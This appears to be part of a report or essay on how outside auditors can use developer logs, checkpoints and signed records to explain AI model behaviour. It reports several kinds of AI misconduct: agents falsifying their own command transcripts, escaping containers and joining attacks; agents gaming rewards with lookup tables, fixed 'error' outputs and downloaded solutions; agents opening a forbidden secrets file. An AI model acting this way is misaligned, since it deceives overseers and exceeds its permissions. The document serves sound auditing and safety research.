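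The weights would have allowed a better test of the agents' motive than the records did. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on the reasons the agents wrote down. With the weights, an auditor could run two groups of agents on impossible tasks and tell one group that nobody will read their transcripts. If the agents who weren't told this were the only ones who tried to tamper with their transcripts, that would be good evidence that fear of the grader was the cause.

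The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose, so they did not look into training. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. One of its researchers also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Such training might explain why the July agents accepted assignments from strangers. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including how the agents' motives arose from training.

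### How the investigators checked what they were given

OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

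The developer then supplied the transcripts of every ExploitGym run from that week that mentioned the board's address, nearly 1,200 in all. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

The investigators learned only from the larger set, not from OpenAI's first selection, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by appearing to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such falsifications. All the ones they found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

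Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, made errors that they sometimes caught late, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also write that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but a report of this kind depends on the developer's goodwill.

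### Finding faulty rewards in training logs

Records from training itself can answer questions that records of an incident can't. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe how the company General Reasoning trained a model with 120 billion weights to work as a team of up to nine agents that share one reward. They trained it in 147 environments and inspected the logs every one to three days. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and used four kinds of check:

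1. **Rules that should always hold.** A session should have only one final result, for example, and every reward should be a finite number.
2. **Failure rates.** The team counted sessions lost to crashes in the environment or the infrastructure.
3. **Suspicious patterns.** They searched commands and outputs for signs of cheating, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code from the site that hosts the solution.
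4. **Unusual scores.** They looked for many sessions with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what it really did.

The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything. Over the whole run, they made 305 fixes in 114 collections of environment code. These are the faults that could reward the wrong behaviour:

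| Fault | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages gave away the answer or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| The same answer every time earned much of the score | 16 |
| Agents could pass off an existing program as one they had written from scratch | 15 |
| Agents could find the solution in files, in the code's history or online | 14 |
| The reward itself was badly designed, for instance by paying for more tool calls | 11 |
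| Agents could store the answers to public test inputs in a table | 2 |

The categories overlap, and a fix doesn't show that agents had exploited the fault, though in some cases they clearly had. One task was to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a computer. An agent instead made a table of the correct outputs for the public test programs. The table scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

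When the team fixed one fault, agents often exploited another. The team removed the solutions from the code's history in one collection of software tasks, but a later audit found that agents had downloaded the solution from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. The average score was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest.

### Why the checkpoint does not show the fault

Another task was to write an interpreter, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, about 75% of the best honest result. In the logs, 53 of 225 sessions had exactly that score, which is how the team found the faulty reward.

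Like GRPO, Avalon-M1's training judges each attempt against the average of its group, with 16 attempts in a group. Suppose that four attempts print "error" and score 28.74, while twelve make an honest start and score 20. The average is

(4 × 28.74 + 12 × 20)/16 = 22.2

Training then makes printing "error" more likely. If a corrected reward gives those four attempts 0, the average falls to 15, and training makes printing "error" less likely. In both cases the weights change slightly, and the network doesn't store the scores.

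An auditor who has only the final checkpoint might notice that the model often prints "error" when an interpreter is hard to write. This habit could have several causes. The reward may have encouraged it, the grader may have wrongly failed honest attempts, or the model may have copied it from examples before reinforcement learning began. Avalon-M1 first trained on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. The developer may also have corrected the reward halfway through training, leaving a weaker form of a habit that the old reward encouraged. An auditor with the logs can look up the reward each attempt received.

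Even with complete logs, some claims about a behavior's origin remain unsettled. Zarov and colleagues also tested ten checkpoints from the run in simulated dilemmas, with 30 runs of each. In one, other agents pressed the model's agents to join a cyberattack. The model's agents never joined, but the share of runs in which one of them reported the problem to the evaluation staff fell from 77% at step 50 of training to 20% at step 100, and was between 0% and 3% from step 150 onward. In another dilemma, where engineers had to sign a doctored safety report, the share of runs with a report to the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, recovered to 68%, and ended at 53%.

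Someone who tested only the last checkpoint would see a model that doesn't report cyberattacks and wouldn't know that it used to. The earlier checkpoints show that the change happened during reinforcement learning, but not why. Zarov and colleagues suspect the model changed because nothing in training rewarded reporting to outsiders. To test this, they would have to train the model again with such a reward, which they plan to try.

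The people who audited these logs also built the model. Their account describes their own mistakes in unusual detail, but no outsider has checked the logs.

### When an evaluator has to take the developer's word

Most evaluators get no logs and have to ask the developer questions instead. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before OpenAI released it in 2025, and its evaluation used an "assurance checklist" of points for OpenAI to confirm. The published report leaves out some of the checklist's details and exact wording. Sato, who answered readers' questions for METR, wrote that none of the omissions affected the conclusions, but readers can't check this.

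For its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured how well the model did on software tasks, then looked for reasons why the result might be far too low. Many of these checks depended on OpenAI's assurance that METR had not missed any tools, features or elicitation techniques that would make the model perform better.

The assurances therefore support only one step of the argument. METR could measure the model's score in its own harness without them, but it needed them to conclude that the model couldn't do much better in another harness. If OpenAI had a private method that doubled the score, METR's measurement would still be correct, but its conclusion about the model's limits would be wrong, and more testing in the same harness wouldn't reveal the error.

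How a model was trained also affects how an evaluator should interpret its reasoning. The agents in July often wrote out plans to falsify their commands, apparently without trying to hide them. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If a developer did reward or punish such reasoning, a model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out, and a clean transcript would be much weaker evidence of safety. An auditor can't easily tell from a transcript whether the model was trained this way.

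Open weights reduce the need for some assurances. An auditor of GLM-5.2 could try any harness or train the model further without asking Z.ai. But the auditor couldn't know how much more Z.ai's own methods would achieve, as the jump in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed.

METR has since gained wider access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's own coding harness and answers to a questionnaire. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post.

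### The case for and against developer access

Casper and colleagues argue that outside-the-box access lets auditors examine how a developer built a system and design better-targeted tests. In the Avalon-M1 logs, for example, the team found a cluster of identical scores and used it to identify which of 147 environments to examine. An outsider would have had to guess that interpreters were worth testing. Training data helped in the same way in the auditing game, where all three teams that found the planted objective could search that data.

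Developers may refuse access to their records because they can contain trade secrets. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained the prototype. Security is a more serious concern, because the July transcripts contain working attack methods and information about other companies the agents had targeted. Casper and colleagues believe that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep such risks low. The METR team used one such safeguard by working on OpenAI's premises, which seems a reasonable compromise when the alternative is no access.

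Investigating with the developer's records is also expensive. The July investigation took three researchers, three visits, $400,000 worth of computing and a lot of OpenAI staff time, and it covered one week of one incident. Few groups could do this regularly, and a small developer might struggle to support it.

The main objection to an audit's reliability is that the developer chooses what to show. The METR team partly overcame this because it had the full message board, which gave it an independent list to compare with the transcripts. If OpenAI had supplied only transcripts, the team could not have calculated that 70% of the activity was missing. Auditors should therefore ask for two sets of records that would be hard to edit consistently, even if each is incomplete.

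Anyone can test a model with open weights without the developer's permission, publish the results without its approval and keep a copy that nobody can deactivate. Other people can also repeat the tests, which is how KataGo's developer confirmed the program's weakness. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat tests on the prototype from July. Repeatable tests on open weights are often better evidence of what a model does than a single confidential investigation, but the developer's records are better evidence of why the model does it.

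### Signed records and released environments

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit should convince readers. They range from an audit of limited length to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The July investigation was far from the highest level because it lasted six days and relied on OpenAI's statement that nobody had edited the transcripts.

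Better records would make higher levels easier to reach. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a method in which a separate program signs a record of each command before the command takes effect. The agent can't reach this program or its cryptographic key, and any later change to the record makes the signature invalid. After the episode, a grader with no network connection calculates the reward from the signed record and the final state of the services the agent used. Anyone who has the record can repeat the calculation.

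Before releasing a task, Ghosh also runs honest solutions, which must score 1, and scripted cheats, which must score 0. The three released tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats. In one task, an agent has to replace a leaked password-like key without opening a file of other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened the file in 11 of 24 episodes, usually by searching every file for leftover copies of the old key. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed these violations. When Ghosh added a paragraph to restate the rule and clarify that such searches count as opening the file, no agent opened it in 24 episodes.

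The method might have prevented the falsified transcripts in July if the signing program had stayed out of the agents' reach. That would have been hard to ensure, because those agents broke out of their containers and eventually gained administrator access to a system they shared. The graders have also been tested only on ordinary agents. In 127 episodes on eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that the graders rewarded, but Ghosh warns that an agent trained against the graders might find one.

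Signing also protects the record from the agent more than from the developer. A developer that runs the signing program could sign false records or hand over only the flattering ones. A valid signature shows that a given record leads to a given reward, but not that the developer trained the released model on that record. To prove that, the developer would also have to commit to a complete list of training episodes before the audit and let someone check the list against the checkpoints.

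Publishing the environments is simpler and may be more useful. Zarov and colleagues trained partly on coding tasks that Xiaomi had released with its MiMo-V2.6 model. They found that in 519 of 2,698 tasks, the solution was still on the main branch of the code, where an agent could look it up. Anyone auditing Xiaomi's model can therefore test whether it looks up solutions. The finding doesn't prove that the model learned to do this, because the released tasks may differ from the ones Xiaomi used. General Reasoning plans to release its own environments and corrected versions of popular public ones. Corrected versions will be better for training new models, but an auditor who wants to explain an existing model needs the uncorrected versions.

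### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers who offer such models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators. It has to cover the training process and "what the model is designed to optimise for", and the latter is the closest the Act comes to requiring a description of the reward.

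Many open-weight developers don't have to produce that documentation. The Act exempts models with a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must produce the documentation, test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must give the documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it.

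California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it has no exemption for open weights. They must publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. California's AB 2013 also requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their training datasets.

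None of these laws requires a developer to publish its training environments, reward code, training logs or intermediate checkpoints. An open-weight developer could comply with all these laws and still leave outsiders unable to find out that its model had earned three quarters of the best honest score by printing "error".
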